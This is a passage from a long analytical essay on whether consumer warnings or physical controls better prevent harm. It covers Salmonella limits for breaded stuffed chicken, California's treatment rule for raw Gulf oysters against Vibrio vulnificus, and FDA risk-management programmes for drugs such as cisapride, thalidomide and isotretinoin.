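HACCP's focus on process control makes sense given the limits of sampling. Suppose a new washing step reduces the share of contaminated units from 1% to 0.1%. The chance that 60 samples detect the remaining contamination falls from 45% to 6%. Tests of the finished product reveal less about the process as it improves, so inspectors need evidence about the process itself. HACCP also ranks higher than cooking instructions in the hierarchy of hazard controls, because it acts before the consumer has to do anything.

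A plant that cooks its products can use a temperature that kills the bacteria as its critical control point, but a raw chicken plant has no such step. It can chill or treat the meat, or leave out the skin. Guran and colleagues, whose study FSIS cites, found Salmonella on 44.7% of chicken breasts with skin and 12.3% without. Farmers can also reduce contamination earlier, for example by vaccinating birds. These measures lower the risk considerably, but someone still has to cook the chicken to kill any remaining bacteria.

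Process control also needs consequences for plants that do it badly. USDA set Salmonella limits for raw meat as a check on HACCP, and tried to shut down Supreme Beef, a Texas hamburger maker, after it failed the tests three times. In *Supreme Beef Processors, Inc. v. United States Department of Agriculture* (2001), the Fifth Circuit ruled that the department had no authority to do so. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Appeals Court Says USDA Exceeded Its Authority With Food Safety Tests* (2001), Salmonella, unlike O157:H7, did not count as an adulterant. The assumption that consumers would cook the meat properly therefore also weakened control inside the plant.

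### Chicken that looked cooked

That assumption is much less reliable for frozen breaded stuffed chicken, such as raw chicken cordon bleu. The manufacturer heats it just enough to set the breading, so the outside may look cooked while the chicken inside is raw. People usually cook it from frozen. It is thicker than most other breaded chicken, and fillings such as cheese and vegetables heat at different rates.

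FSIS counted 14 Salmonella outbreaks linked to these products between 1998 and 2021, with 195 reported illnesses and 41 hospitalizations. The products made up less than 0.15% of the US chicken supply but accounted for about 5% of chicken-related Salmonella outbreaks from 1998 to 2020.

Manufacturers and FSIS repeatedly tried to solve the problem with better instructions. In a 1998 outbreak, most patients had used a microwave and none reported using a food thermometer. The manufacturer revised its label afterward. After another outbreak in 2005, the manufacturer involved also changed its label, and FSIS issued a public alert. Two more outbreaks followed in 2005 and 2006, and again most patients had used microwaves and none had checked the temperature.

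FSIS then told manufacturers to state on the package that the product was uncooked and that consumers must heat it to 165°F (74°C), measured with a thermometer. Manufacturers made further changes to their cooking instructions after outbreaks in 2015 and 2016, but an outbreak in 2021 still caused 36 reported illnesses and put 12 people in hospital, the most of any outbreak in the series. FSIS describes these products as properly labelled.

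This history is not a controlled test of labels, because nobody knows how many people would have fallen ill with the old ones. FSIS also accepts that outbreaks had become slightly less frequent. The 2021 outbreak weakens trade groups' objection that many of the investigations concerned outdated packaging. Many patients in the investigations fell ill despite using an oven, so some people had followed at least the most prominent part of the instructions without making the chicken safe.

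### What people did in the kitchen

An experiment by Cates and colleagues (2020) helps explain why the labels did so little. Researchers at RTI International and North Carolina State University, working for FSIS, watched people prepare meals in a test kitchen. The third of the study's five rounds examined frozen stuffed chicken, with participants split evenly between control and treatment groups.

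According to FSIS, 99% of participants read the manufacturer's instructions, but nearly a quarter said they were unsure whether the product was raw or cooked, 22% said they did not know it was raw, and 11% believed it was fully cooked. Many did not use a thermometer to check that the chicken had reached 165°F, and some judged by time, appearance or touch instead. When asked about their habits at home, 38% said they did not use their thermometer for such products.

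Cross-contamination is a separate danger, because bacteria can spread from the raw chicken to hands, surfaces and food that won't be cooked. Many participants did not wash their hands adequately during preparation. Cates and colleagues thought this was probably because the product was frozen and breaded, unlike ordinary raw poultry. If so, its misleading appearance made two precautions fail together, since a person who thinks the chicken is cooked has less reason to check its temperature or to wash after touching it.

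People in a test kitchen know that researchers are watching, so they may be more careful than at home. But someone who mistakes the product for cooked chicken may still heat it for the full time on the package. The experiment is clearer evidence of confusion and missed checks than of how many portions remained dangerous.

In a larger survey, Marshall and colleagues (2022) asked thousands of people about their cooking equipment. Labels typically specify an oven and warn against microwaves, but 54% of those who prepared the products used another appliance, either alone or along with an oven. About 30% used air fryers and 29% used microwaves, and some used several appliances. The answers were self-reported, and an air fryer may heat the chicken enough. Still, the instructions depend on people using an oven, which more than half did not do consistently. FSIS notes that some people may also lack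 access to the recommended appliance.

### How much to ask of the cook

There is still a good case for making consumers responsible for cooking. Heating meat to a safe temperature kills Salmonella whatever its source, including bacteria that spread after the meat left the plant, which no sampling scheme can do. Cooking takes little extra effort, since people would heat the food anyway, and it lets shops sell raw meat that would be hard to make sterile. Most people cook meat well enough most of the time.

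Trade groups added that FSIS had not shown that stuffed chicken needs a higher temperature than other raw poultry. FSIS answered that the legal question is whether people actually reach the required temperature, and did not claim that stuffed chicken needs a higher one. FSIS had advised consumers to take readings at several points in the product, but conceded that this "is not always practical or accurate". A manufacturer has a weak basis for blaming the cook when careful people struggle to follow the instruction.

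The argument that cooks are responsible for safety is also uncomfortable when someone else suffers from their mistakes, as with the children in the Jack in the Box outbreak, who did not cook their hamburgers. The argument is strongest where the danger is familiar, the remedy is easy, and the product looks as risky as it is. Whole raw chicken roughly fits that description, but breaded stuffed chicken does not, so a rule that treats them differently is more reasonable than one that trusts or distrusts all cooks.

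### The 2024 limit and its cost

In April 2023 FSIS proposed to treat these products as adulterated if they contained at least one colony-forming unit (roughly one bacterium that can multiply) of Salmonella per gram. It adopted the limit on 1 May 2024, to take effect a year later. Inspectors would test the raw chicken before the plant stuffed and breaded it. If a batch failed, the plant could use it for something else, such as fully cooked food.

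A product typically contains 70 to 88 grams of chicken, so at the limit of 1 CFU per gram it carries 70 to 88 bacteria. FSIS assumed that even partial cooking kills about 68% of them, which would leave 22 to 28. In a World Health Organization model, the chance of illness was 13% for someone who swallows 100 bacteria and 0.25% for someone who swallows one. FSIS therefore still relied on cooking to kill some of the bacteria, but it assumed only a level of care that outbreak patients had shown was realistic.

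Industry groups proposed a limit of at least 10 CFU per gram. One trade association argued for basing the limit on the dose of a common Salmonella type that would sicken half of the people exposed, which it calculated as 38 to 48 CFU per gram. FSIS replied, convincingly, that a public health standard could not be based on a dose that sickens half of those exposed, and that some other types can cause illness at much lower doses.

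The industry's objections about cost are stronger. FSIS estimated that the policy would cost the six plants that make these products a total of $5.29 million a year, and FSIS another $0.02 million. The plants' costs come mainly from testing, holding chicken while waiting for results, and selling rejected chicken for other uses at about a third of its value. For the three smallest producers, the costs could approach 4.2% of their revenue from these products.

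At $4,682 per illness, the policy would have to prevent 1,134 illnesses a year for its health benefits alone to cover its cost. FSIS multiplies reported cases by 25.5 to account for unreported ones. With 195 reported illnesses over 24 years, that comes to only about 200 a year. Preventing all of them would save around $1 million a year, less than a fifth of the policy's cost.

FSIS's favourable result depends on the value of avoided recalls. FSIS valued each prevented outbreak and recall at $34.99 million, of which $33.57 million is money the industry would save. At that value, the policy pays for itself if it prevents one such event every 6.6 years. Outbreaks had been occurring every 1.36 years on average, but not all of them had led to a recall. Manufacturers could also reasonably ask why they needed a regulation to make them avoid their own losses. One answer is that recalls are rare for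 any single company, while a company that tests must pay for it every month and may lose sales to competitors that don't.

FSIS had planned to test chicken that plants had already prepared for stuffing, which is hard to sell for anything else. In one useful concession, it agreed to test the incoming meat instead. But trade groups were right that testing by itself does not remove bacteria, so the policy depended on plants choosing cleaner meat or improving their controls to avoid having lots rejected.

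### Delay and withdrawal

FSIS never began the routine testing. In April 2025 it moved the start from May to November. In December, FSIS's *Delayed Verification Sampling of Not Ready-to-Eat Breaded Stuffed Chicken Products* (2025) postponed testing indefinitely because of false positives. A study by the Agricultural Research Service, another USDA agency, had found that the planned method would report a sample containing 0.9 CFU per gram as over the limit 75% of the time, and a sample containing 0.5 CFU per gram 40% of the time.

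A false positive could cost a plant much of the value of a lot that met the legal standard. But the chicken in that lot may still contain Salmonella. A portion at 0.5 CFU per gram carries 35 to 44 bacteria before cooking. FSIS could wrongly reject fewer lots by acting only on higher readings, but it would then miss more lots that are over the limit.

Inspectors usually test other foods only for whether a pathogen is present, which avoids this problem. Far more chicken would have failed a presence test here. FSIS expected about 97% of tested chicken to fall below the numerical limit, but it reported that 27% of stuffed chicken products from shops tested positive for Salmonella when laboratories used FSIS methods and a larger test portion.

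Consumer Reports called the delay unfounded in June 2026 and asked USDA for information about testing methods that the department had first approved and then found inadequate (Beach, 2026, *Consumer Reports wants USDA to release information about Salmonella testing*). In 2024, FSIS described its method as validated at 1 CFU per gram. The later study is a legitimate reason to reconsider, but publishing the underlying data would help outsiders judge whether it justifies a delay with no end date.

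The December notice postponed enforcement but did not revoke the legal definition, so stuffed chicken at or above the limit still counts as adulterated. But without routine testing, inspectors are unlikely to find much of it before someone falls ill.

FSIS had also been working on a wider framework to reduce Salmonella in raw poultry, but USDA withdrew the proposal in April 2025, according to Consumer Reports. The organisation says that Salmonella infects about 1.35 million Americans a year, that poultry causes nearly a fifth of these cases, and that infections from poultry have risen over the past decade. Trade groups had told FSIS that illness from chicken had fallen over a similar period. One claim covers all poultry and the other only chicken, and they may use different data, so neither shows how much the framework would have achieved.

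On 26 June 2026 USDA announced a voluntary pilot that returns to process control. According to The Poultry Site's *USDA launches Salmonella pilot project for raw poultry plants* (2026), plants can either measure Salmonella at several points along the production line, which the industry calls biomapping, or add proven critical control points to their HACCP plans. They may also ask to test carcasses less often. Unlike a test of the finished product, biomapping could show where contamination enters or increases. But plants with good controls are probably the most likely to volunteer, so the results may look better than those of the whole industry.

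## Warnings and treatment for raw oysters

Cooking protects people who eat chicken because they already plan to cook it, but people who order raw oysters want them uncooked, so following a cooking instruction would mean giving up what they ordered. California relied on warnings for 12 years to protect people from *Vibrio vulnificus*, a dangerous bacterium found in oysters, and then required treatment of the riskiest oysters. Other states did not require treatment, so this is a rare chance to compare a warning with a physical control for the same hazard.

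### A danger to a minority of eaters

*V. vulnificus* lives naturally in warm seawater and is most abundant in oysters from the Gulf of Mexico between April and November. Most healthy people who swallow it do not become ill, but in people with liver disease, diabetes, cancer or weakened immunity, it can invade the bloodstream and kill within days. *Food Safety* (2011), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), counts about 32 illnesses a year from raw or undercooked oysters since 2000, and about half of the patients died.

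Testing cannot separate safe oysters from dangerous ones. The review *Vibrio vulnificus: An Environmental and Clinical Burden* cites research that found the bacterium in 100% of Gulf oysters harvested from May to October, so a test for its presence would reject the whole summer harvest. Measuring the amount in a sample would not show that the rest are safe, because levels can differ between oysters taken from the same water at the same time, according to the California Department of Public Health's *Initial Statement of Reasons for Proposed Raw Oysters Regulations* (2013). The usual safety checks test for signs of pollution such as sewage and do not detect this bacterium, which diners cannot see, smell or taste.

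### The warnings and who noticed them

In March 1991 California became the first state to require shops and restaurants selling raw Gulf oysters to post a warning, as the Los Angeles Times' *Gulf Coast Oyster Warnings Posted* reported. The warning said that raw oysters could cause severe illness or death in people with liver disease, cancer or other chronic illnesses that weaken the immune system. The state asked only people at risk to abstain, leaving healthy people free to eat raw oysters.

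The Los Angeles County Department of Health Services' *Prevention of Vibrio vulnificus Infections* (1996) describes 11 people in the county who caught the infection after eating raw oysters between May 1993 and October 1995. Seven of them died. Ten of the 11 mainly spoke Spanish, and only half could read or understand English. Investigators interviewed the patients, or relatives and friends, and concluded that eight had apparently received no warning. A doctor had warned one man, but he believed he could recognise a bad oyster by its look or smell.

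Inspectors also visited 103 restaurants that served raw Gulf oysters. Thirty had no warning sign, and more than half had either no sign or one that was hard to see. Only seven printed a warning on the menu. The inspectors mostly chose restaurants with Hispanic customers or a known trade in raw oysters, so these figures may not represent the whole county, but they cover the places where a warning mattered most.

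In 1997 California tightened the rule by requiring sellers to give the warning in both English and Spanish, on a prominent sign, on each menu or on a card at each table. Sellers were exempt if they offered oysters treated to reduce the bacterium, which gave them a reason to choose treatment. Illnesses and deaths continued. In 2002 a man died after eating two raw oysters at a neighbour's home, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Death Linked to Raw Oysters Prompts Health Warning*. Guests don't see warning signs in the shop where their host bought the food.

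*A Baseline Survey of Raw Oyster Consumers in Four States*, by Flattery and Bashin, reports on telephone interviews with 1,963 people who ate raw oysters, held in late 2001 and early 2002. Half knew that people with liver disease should avoid raw oysters. In California, more than ten years after the signs first appeared, only 40% knew, compared with 62% in Florida and 65% in Louisiana, where health departments had run active education programmes. The signs clearly had not made the danger common knowledge, though the gap doesn't show that signs teach people nothing, because the states differ in other ways too.

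Knowledge didn't always change what people ate. Among those with a condition that put them at risk, 42% said they did nothing to reduce that risk, and the steps others took were usually ineffective. People at risk also ate raw oysters more often than average, about ten times a year rather than six. Age may explain part of this, since people over 65 also ate them more often.

A warning protects a customer only if the seller displays it and the customer reads it, knows it applies to them, and orders something else. If each of these four steps independently succeeded 80% of the time, the warning would protect only 41% of the people it was meant for. People with liver disease are especially likely not to know that the warning applies to them, because the disease often has no symptoms until its later stages.

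GAO reported that a follow-up survey in 2004, after more education, found no significant increase in overall knowledge of the risk or in the share of high-risk people who had stopped eating raw oysters. One state official told GAO that some of the most vulnerable people, such as alcoholics with liver disease, were risk takers who refused to change their habits.

### California's 2003 rule and what followed

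On 14 April 2003 California banned the sale of raw Gulf oysters harvested from April to October unless a scientifically validated treatment had reduced the bacterium to an undetectable level. The state defined undetectable as fewer than three bacteria per gram, using a statistical estimate called the most probable number. Untreated Gulf oysters harvested in the other five months could still be sold with the warning.

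In *Impact of 2003 State Regulation on Raw Oyster–associated Vibrio vulnificus Illnesses*, Vugia, Tabnak and colleagues (2013) compared reported cases from 1991 to 2002 with those from 2003 to 2010. They first counted California patients who had eaten oysters, raw or cooked, including some whose route of infection was uncertain. They then counted only patients with foodborne infections who had eaten raw oysters and no other seafood, both in California and in the rest of the country.

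| Patients | Median illnesses a year, 1991–2002 | Median illnesses a year, 2003–2010 | Median deaths a year, 1991–2002 | Median deaths a year, 2003–2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, any oysters | 5.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 |
| California, raw oysters only | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Other states, raw oysters only | 10.5 | 15 | 5 | 6.5 |

In the broader Californian group, there were 57 illnesses and 38 deaths in the 12 years before the rule, and four illnesses and one death in the eight years after it. At the earlier average rate, there would have been 38 illnesses and about 25 deaths in those eight years. Illnesses therefore fell by about 89% and deaths by about 96%, compared with a period when sellers already had to post warnings.

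The narrower group went from 27 illnesses and 20 deaths to none. Chance is an unlikely explanation. If the rule had cut the risk by only 80%, and cases had otherwise continued at their earlier average, the chance of eight years without a case would be about 3%.

A general decline in the disease is also an unlikely explanation, because illnesses rose in other states. Part of that rise may be due to better reporting, since infections became nationally notifiable only in 2007. Some Californian cases may also have gone unreported, but Vugia and colleagues reasonably argue that this would have been true both before and after the rule, and that doctors are likely to recognise and report such a severe disease.

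Californians also don't seem to have stopped eating raw oysters. In surveys in three counties around San Francisco, about 2% of people had eaten them in the previous week, both in 2002–2003 and in 2006–2007. The surveys did not record where the oysters came from, and some restaurants may have switched to Pacific oysters, which carry less of the bacterium, instead of buying treated ones. The study therefore measures the effect of the whole rule, not of the treatment alone. With either kind of oyster, protection no longer depended on whether a diner had read a sign.

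The study is less informative about how much good the warnings did, because its counts begin in 1991, the year the first signs went up, and there is no earlier period for comparison. The counts also leave out people who read a sign and ordered something else. Vugia and colleagues take the high share of Hispanic patients, 23 of the 27, as evidence that the Spanish warnings had failed, but they also mention that chronic liver disease is more common among Hispanic people, which could partly explain the high share. The results do show that the warnings left most of the harm in place, since a physical control introduced later removed it.

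### How treatment works, and the objections to it

Oyster processors can reduce the bacterium with high pressure, quick freezing, or mild heat, which involves warming the oysters in water and then cooling them. Irradiation also works, but no Gulf processor was using it commercially in 2011. Under national guidelines, a processor has to show that its method can reduce the bacterium from 100,000 per gram to fewer than 30. Inspectors can check these treatments at the plant, but they can't tell whether millions of diners have understood a warning sign.

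Taste is a legitimate objection to requiring treatment. Freezing kills the oyster and changes its flavour and texture, as Valigra notes in the trade magazine *Food Quality & Safety*. Studies cited in GAO's report generally found that consumers preferred untreated oysters, and those who accepted treated ones were not necessarily willing to pay more. Most raw-oyster eaters also have little to gain from treatment. In Flattery and Bashin's survey, about 13% of them reported a condition that put them at high risk, so a treatment rule changes the product for roughly seven people to protect one. The case for such a rule depends on how often the infection kills and how many people at risk do not know it or do not act on it.

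Cost was the other main objection. A 2011 study by RTI International, commissioned by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), estimated that treating all warm-season Gulf oysters meant for raw consumption would require an initial investment of $6 million to $32 million. This excluded land and the construction of five or six central plants for small processors that had no room for the equipment. FDA estimated that the illnesses cost the country about $124 million a year. An official of the Interstate Shellfish Sanitation Conference (ISSC), a body of state regulators, federal agencies and industry representatives that sets national shellfish guidelines, called this too high because it ignored the victims' age and existing illnesses. Even a quarter of FDA's estimate would be $31 million a year, close to the top of the investment range. The comparison favours treatment, but it leaves out running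 costs and the possible closure of small businesses.

The Gulf states preferred stricter cooling rules, which slow the growth of the bacterium after harvest. Starting in May 2010, for example, Louisiana harvesters had to refrigerate summer oysters within one hour. GAO estimated that with full compliance these rules would cut illnesses from Louisiana oysters in August by 30% to 47%. If harvesters complied for only 80% of the oysters, the reduction would be 15% to 23%.

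Full compliance was unlikely because harvesters recorded their own times and inspectors could not verify them. Two large processors told GAO that mislabelling was widespread because raw oysters sold for more. Sellers were selling oysters as fit to eat raw when they should have been treated or shucked (removed from the shell for cooking), and the ISSC traced deaths to this practice. Mislabelling can also defeat a treatment rule, so inspectors also need to check that treatment took place.

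### The federal plan of 2009

In October 2009 FDA announced that it would require treatment of all warm-season Gulf oysters sold for raw consumption, beginning in 2011. Michael Taylor, who had declared *E. coli* O157:H7 an adulterant in ground beef 15 years earlier, presented the plan to the ISSC. Since 2001 FDA and the ISSC had relied mainly on education and cooling, with a goal of cutting the illness rate by 60% by the end of 2008. The rate fell by only about 35%, and that figure included California, where treatment was responsible for much of the improvement.

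The ISSC (2009) replied that FDA had not consulted it, even though a 1984 agreement required FDA to do so. It conceded that FDA might be right to call the existing goals too modest, but warned that many states would probably not enforce the new policy and that Gulf states might set weaker rules for oysters sold within their borders. Some members of Congress also objected. In November FDA suspended the plan until a study could show how to introduce treatment quickly, safely and economically.

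The RTI study found that the industry lacked enough treatment capacity and would need at least two to three years to build it. FDA had believed capacity was sufficient, partly because of a 2003 industry survey that did not cover whether plants would treat their competitors' oysters. GAO considered even RTI's timetable poorly supported. Louisiana and Texas also passed laws in 2011 to exempt oysters harvested and sold in-state from any federal treatment requirement.

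These were good reasons not to impose the rule in 2011 but weaker reasons to abandon it, because processors have little incentive to build capacity for a treatment that most of their customers do not have to buy. In 2001, GAO had already recommended a detailed plan for building that capacity. FDA could have set a later date and phased the requirement in.

The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, petitioned the FDA in 2012 to require that the bacterium be undetectable in shellfish sold to be eaten raw. In June 2016 it sued the agency for failing to respond (Nestle 2016, *CSPI and Public Citizen sue the FDA over absurd delays*).

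### California's rule today

California's seasonal restriction is still in force, but with a looser limit. The ISSC had relaxed its definition of "nondetectable" from fewer than three bacteria per gram to fewer than 30, and in 2005 it censured California for keeping the stricter one. Further sanctions could have stopped Californian dealers from selling shellfish in other states. Since 1 April 2015, the state has accepted summer Gulf oysters treated to below 30 bacteria per gram, according to the California Department of Public Health's *Restrictions on Raw Gulf Oysters*.

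The change probably reduces safety only slightly. An international risk assessment cited by the California Department of Public Health predicted 1.2 illnesses a year nationwide if raw oysters met the limit of 30, and 0.16 if they met the limit of three. The department also reported in 2013 that the FDA had documented no infections linked to oysters treated to the looser standard since those oysters came on the market in 2005.

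A more serious gap is that the restriction covers only Gulf oysters. Vugia and colleagues point out that summer oysters from the Mid-Atlantic coast carry nearly as much of the bacterium. *Severe Vibrio vulnificus Infections During Heat Waves* describes 11 infections in North Carolina, Connecticut and New York in July and August 2023, five of them fatal. These cases may not all have come from oysters, because seawater can also infect open wounds. Still, a rule based on where oysters grow may need to change as northern waters warm.

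## Warning labels and restricted distribution of medicines

Regulators knew that summer Gulf oysters carried *V. vulnificus*, but they may learn of a rare and serious harm from a new medicine only after many thousands of people have taken it, because pre-approval trials are too small to reveal it. They can then warn doctors and patients, restrict who gets the medicine, or withdraw it. US regulators have done all three, sometimes with the same drug.

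### Why trials before approval miss rare harms

Trials have the same limit as samples of meat. If a medicine harms a fraction *p* of patients, a trial of *n* patients sees no cases with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of seeing none satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it is the bound applied earlier to OpenAI's sessions without a serious failure. If none of 3,000 trial patients suffers a particular harm, the true rate could still be about 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence. At that rate, a medicine that a million people later take would harm 1,000 of them. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 patients.

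*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to judging evidence of harm from treatments, advises that when a study reports no cases of harm, readers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, how many patients they studied and for how long. A 12-week trial can't find a harm that takes six months to appear, however many people take part.

Rare harms often fall on a small group of patients, and a trial can provide almost no information about their risk. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule of three also applies to subgroups. If only 150 of the 3,000 patients had heart disease and none of them experienced the harm, the rate among people with heart disease could still be as high as 2%. Because the rule gives an upper limit, it can also make an unobserved harm look more common than it is.

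### Warnings that changed little

Cisapride, a heartburn drug that went on sale in the United States in 1993, could cause fatal disturbances of the heart rhythm, mainly in the minority of users who had certain illnesses or took certain other medicines, such as the antibiotic erythromycin. In June 1998 the FDA declared the drug contraindicated for these patients, meaning they should not take it. The agency strengthened the boxed warning on the label, and the manufacturer sent a letter to health professionals.

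In *Contraindicated use of cisapride*, Smalley, Shatin and colleagues (2000) measured the warning's effect using records from two managed care organisations and one state's Medicaid programme, which insures people on low incomes. They compared 24,840 people who received the drug in the year before the warning with 22,459 who received it in the year after. The share who should not have taken it fell from 26% to 24% at one organisation, from 30% to 28% at the other, and from 60% to 58% in Medicaid. The reduction was also minor among new users, so reluctance to interrupt treatment that seemed to be working does not fully explain the warning's failure.

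The study had no comparison group, so another factor could have hidden a large effect of the warning. But that factor would have had to increase contraindicated use by nearly as much as the warning reduced it, at all three sites. The records may overstate the danger, because a patient with two overlapping prescriptions may not have taken both drugs at once, but this would affect both years.

Worst Pills, Best Pills, a consumer guide to medicines, describes an analysis of insurance claims through 1998 that counted cisapride prescriptions overlapping with prescriptions for contraindicated drugs. Overlaps occurred in 3.4% of the 131,485 cisapride prescriptions written after warnings first appeared on the label. This rate is far below Smalley and colleagues' figures, partly because the analysis counted prescriptions instead of people and left out patients whose illnesses made cisapride unsafe.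 The same doctor had prescribed both drugs in half of the overlaps, so poor communication between doctors can't explain those cases.

By the end of 1999 the FDA had received reports of 80 deaths linked to heart rhythm problems in people taking cisapride, though such reports do not prove that the drug caused each death. The label had failed to keep the drug away from patients at risk. Public Citizen's *Letter Requesting Ban on Cisapride (Propulsid)* dates the announcement that marketing would stop to 23 March 2000. British regulators also suspended the drug, explaining that earlier action had had "only a limited effect" on dangerous combinations, according to the trade publication Pink Sheet. *Drug-drug interactions and QT prolongation as a commonly assessed cardiac effect* reports that some US patients could still get cisapride afterwards through an investigational programme with set criteria.

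The diabetes drug troglitazone could damage the liver, so its label told doctors to test patients' liver enzymes repeatedly. The drug left the US market in March 2000, three years after its launch, following reports of 90 cases of liver failure. *A Retrospective Review of Thiazolidinediones with Development of a Troglitazone Conversion Protocol* (Lindsey, Graham and McMurphy, 2003) examined patients' charts at one veterans' hospital. Only 40% of troglitazone patients had a liver test before starting the drug, and only 6% had all the later tests.

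The figure can be this low even if doctors are not careless. If a patient needs eight tests and each has a 70% chance of taking place, only about 6% of patients will have all eight. The same hospital did better with rosiglitazone, a related drug that reached the market in 1999, perhaps because doctors had by then heard about troglitazone. Of the patients taking rosiglitazone, 71% had the first test and 54% had all the later ones. One hospital may not be typical, but even its better result left nearly half of the patients without full monitoring. Liver tests also protect patients only if the damage develops slowly enough for a test to find it in time.

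### Making the pharmacy wait for a test

In 2007 Congress gave the FDA the power to require a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS), a plan that a manufacturer must carry out to control a specific serious risk. *FDA Lacks Comprehensive Data to Determine Whether Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies* (2013), a report by the US health department's inspector general, describes the options. The mildest plans give patients a leaflet or send information to doctors. The strictest can require certified prescribers and pharmacies, limit where the drug may be dispensed, require laboratory results before dispensing, or enrol every patient in a registry.

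The FDA can impose its strictest controls only on a drug that would be unacceptable without them, meaning one it would otherwise refuse to approve or would withdraw. The controls must match a specific risk listed on the label and must not unduly burden patients' access to the drug.

Thalidomide, the sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children around 1960, is now a treatment for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Brown, Kesselheim and Sarpatwari (2023), in *Analysis of risk evaluation and mitigation strategies for teratogenic drugs*, compare its US programme with those for other drugs that can harm a pregnancy. It works in five steps:

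1. The prescriber, the pharmacy and the patient register. The prescriber explains the risks and emergency contraception, and both prescriber and patient sign a statement that they understand.
2. A woman who could become pregnant starts using two forms of contraception at least four weeks before treatment, or commits to abstinence. Men must also take precautions, because the drug may pass into semen.
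3. She has more than one laboratory pregnancy test before the first dose.
4. The prescriber or pharmacist checks that the result is negative, and only then does the pharmacy dispense a limited supply.
5. Tests continue every week for the first month and at least monthly after that. She also keeps using contraception for a time after treatment ends.

The fourth step is the main difference from a warning label. Safe use of cisapride depended on doctors remembering when not to prescribe it, whereas pharmacies don't fill a thalidomide prescription without a negative test. Limiting how much is dispensed at a time makes the later tests enforceable, since a patient with six months of tablets at home could miss five monthly tests without the pharmacy noticing.

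Brown and colleagues point out that few women who could become pregnant have multiple myeloma, which thalidomide treats. A low number of pregnancies among thalidomide patients would be weak evidence that the programme works. Isotretinoin, an acne drug, is a much harder test because many young women take it.

### Pregnancies under iPLEDGE

Isotretinoin can cause severe birth defects, and an earlier programme called SMART had only limited success in preventing exposed pregnancies. At the FDA's request, the four manufacturers created a stricter programme, iPLEDGE. According to *What Is the Best Approach to Reducing Birth Defects Associated with Isotretinoin?*, everyone in the distribution chain must register, including wholesalers and male patients. Before a woman receives her first supply, her doctor enters two negative pregnancy tests and the two forms of contraception she has chosen. Every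 month she takes another test, and she and her doctor separately enter her contraceptive methods, which must match.

Pregnancies continued, with more than 4,600 reported between 2006 and 2017, according to *Compliance with the European Pregnancy Prevention Programme in Isotretinoin Treatment*. The rate peaked at 0.65% in the programme's first year and then stayed between 0.3% and 0.5% a year.

The pharmacy can verify a woman's monthly pregnancy test, but nobody can verify what happens between tests. She may forget a contraceptive pill, or conceive a few days after a negative result and take the drug for weeks before the next test. The monthly check can stop a pregnant woman from getting more of the drug, but preventing pregnancy still depends on a user precaution, her contraception.

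It is unclear how much iPLEDGE improved on SMART. *Compliance with the European Pregnancy Prevention Programme* cites evidence that exposed pregnancies did not fall significantly. But *Isotretinoin; A review on the Utilization Pattern in Pregnancy* describes a study at Kaiser Permanente, a Californian health system, and reports a significant fall. The study included 9,912 courses of treatment across both programmes and 29 exposed pregnancies, which are too few to settle much. If each programme had covered half the courses, a fall from 17 exposed pregnancies to 12 would be a reduction of about 29%, but it could easily arise by chance. The review also reports that contraceptive use rose slightly just after iPLEDGE began, but that the pattern did not change in the longer run.

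Comparisons between countries are no more encouraging. Canada's voluntary programme calls for two negative pregnancy tests before treatment and two forms of contraception. Among 59,271 Canadian women who took isotretinoin, there were between 186 and 367 pregnancies during treatment (3.1 to 6.2 per 1,000 users), depending on how pregnancy was defined, according to *Using Natural Language Processing to Examine the Uptake, Content, and Readability*. *Use of isotretinoin among girls and women of childbearing age* gives nearly the same range for the United States (3.3 to 6.5) and Germany (3.5 to 6.7).

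The American checks may still prevent some pregnancies, since these figures are not directly comparable. The US range comes from reports to the FDA and covers 1997 to 2017, including years before iPLEDGE, while the Canadian range comes from administrative records. Women in the three countries may also differ in ways that affect the risk. But if mandatory checks prevented most of the pregnancies that occur under a voluntary programme, the American figure should probably be clearly lower, especially since some pregnancies go unreported.

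The strictness of the rules also does not always match the evidence. Brown and colleagues found strict rules for some drugs with no human data on birth defects, but only recommendations for mycophenolate, a transplant drug with good evidence of harm. The isotretinoin and thalidomide programmes require women with an intrauterine device to use a second contraceptive. Doctors ordinarily consider the device sufficient alone, so this requirement adds a burden but probably little protection.

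### Whether the FDA can tell if its programmes work

The Inspector General's 2013 report examined 49 REMS that manufacturers had assessed and the FDA had reviewed. It relied on the FDA's own judgements of whether each was meeting its goals.

| FDA's judgement | All 49 REMS | The 19 with the strictest controls |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting all goals | 7 | 1 |
| Not meeting all goals | 21 | 8 |
| Could not determine | 17 | 8 |
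| No judgement recorded | 4 | 2 |

The other 18 programmes may still have prevented harm, even though the last column shows only one success. Many goals concern knowledge, and the most common failing was that patients or prescribers knew too little about the risks. A patient who does badly in a survey may still be safe because the pharmacy won't dispense the medicine without a test. Doctors may also prescribe badly even when they are well informed.

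The more serious finding was that the FDA often could not tell whether the controls worked. Almost half of the manufacturers' assessments left out information the agency had requested, and it had no power to penalise manufacturers for the omissions. Of 22 deficiencies its reviewers had identified in earlier assessments, 19 remained in the next ones. The law required the agency to evaluate the strictest controls for at least one drug every year, but it completed only one such evaluation between 2008 and the end of 2011.

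Seven years later the same office, the HHS Office of Inspector General, reviewed two opioid programmes in *FDA's Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies* (2020). One covered fast-acting fentanyl products and required prescribers and pharmacies to be certified. The other covered long-acting opioids and relied mainly on voluntary training for prescribers. Manufacturers repeatedly missed the targets for this training.

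The FDA could not determine how much these programmes had contributed to the 34% fall in opioid prescribing from its 2012 peak, because it had no baseline data and could not separate their effect from that of other measures against the opioid crisis. Some manufacturers also ran deceptive marketing that contradicted the safety messages. In 2018 the agency changed the goal for long-acting opioids from reducing harm to educating prescribers. Success became easier to measure, but the number of doctors trained does not show whether fewer patients overdose.

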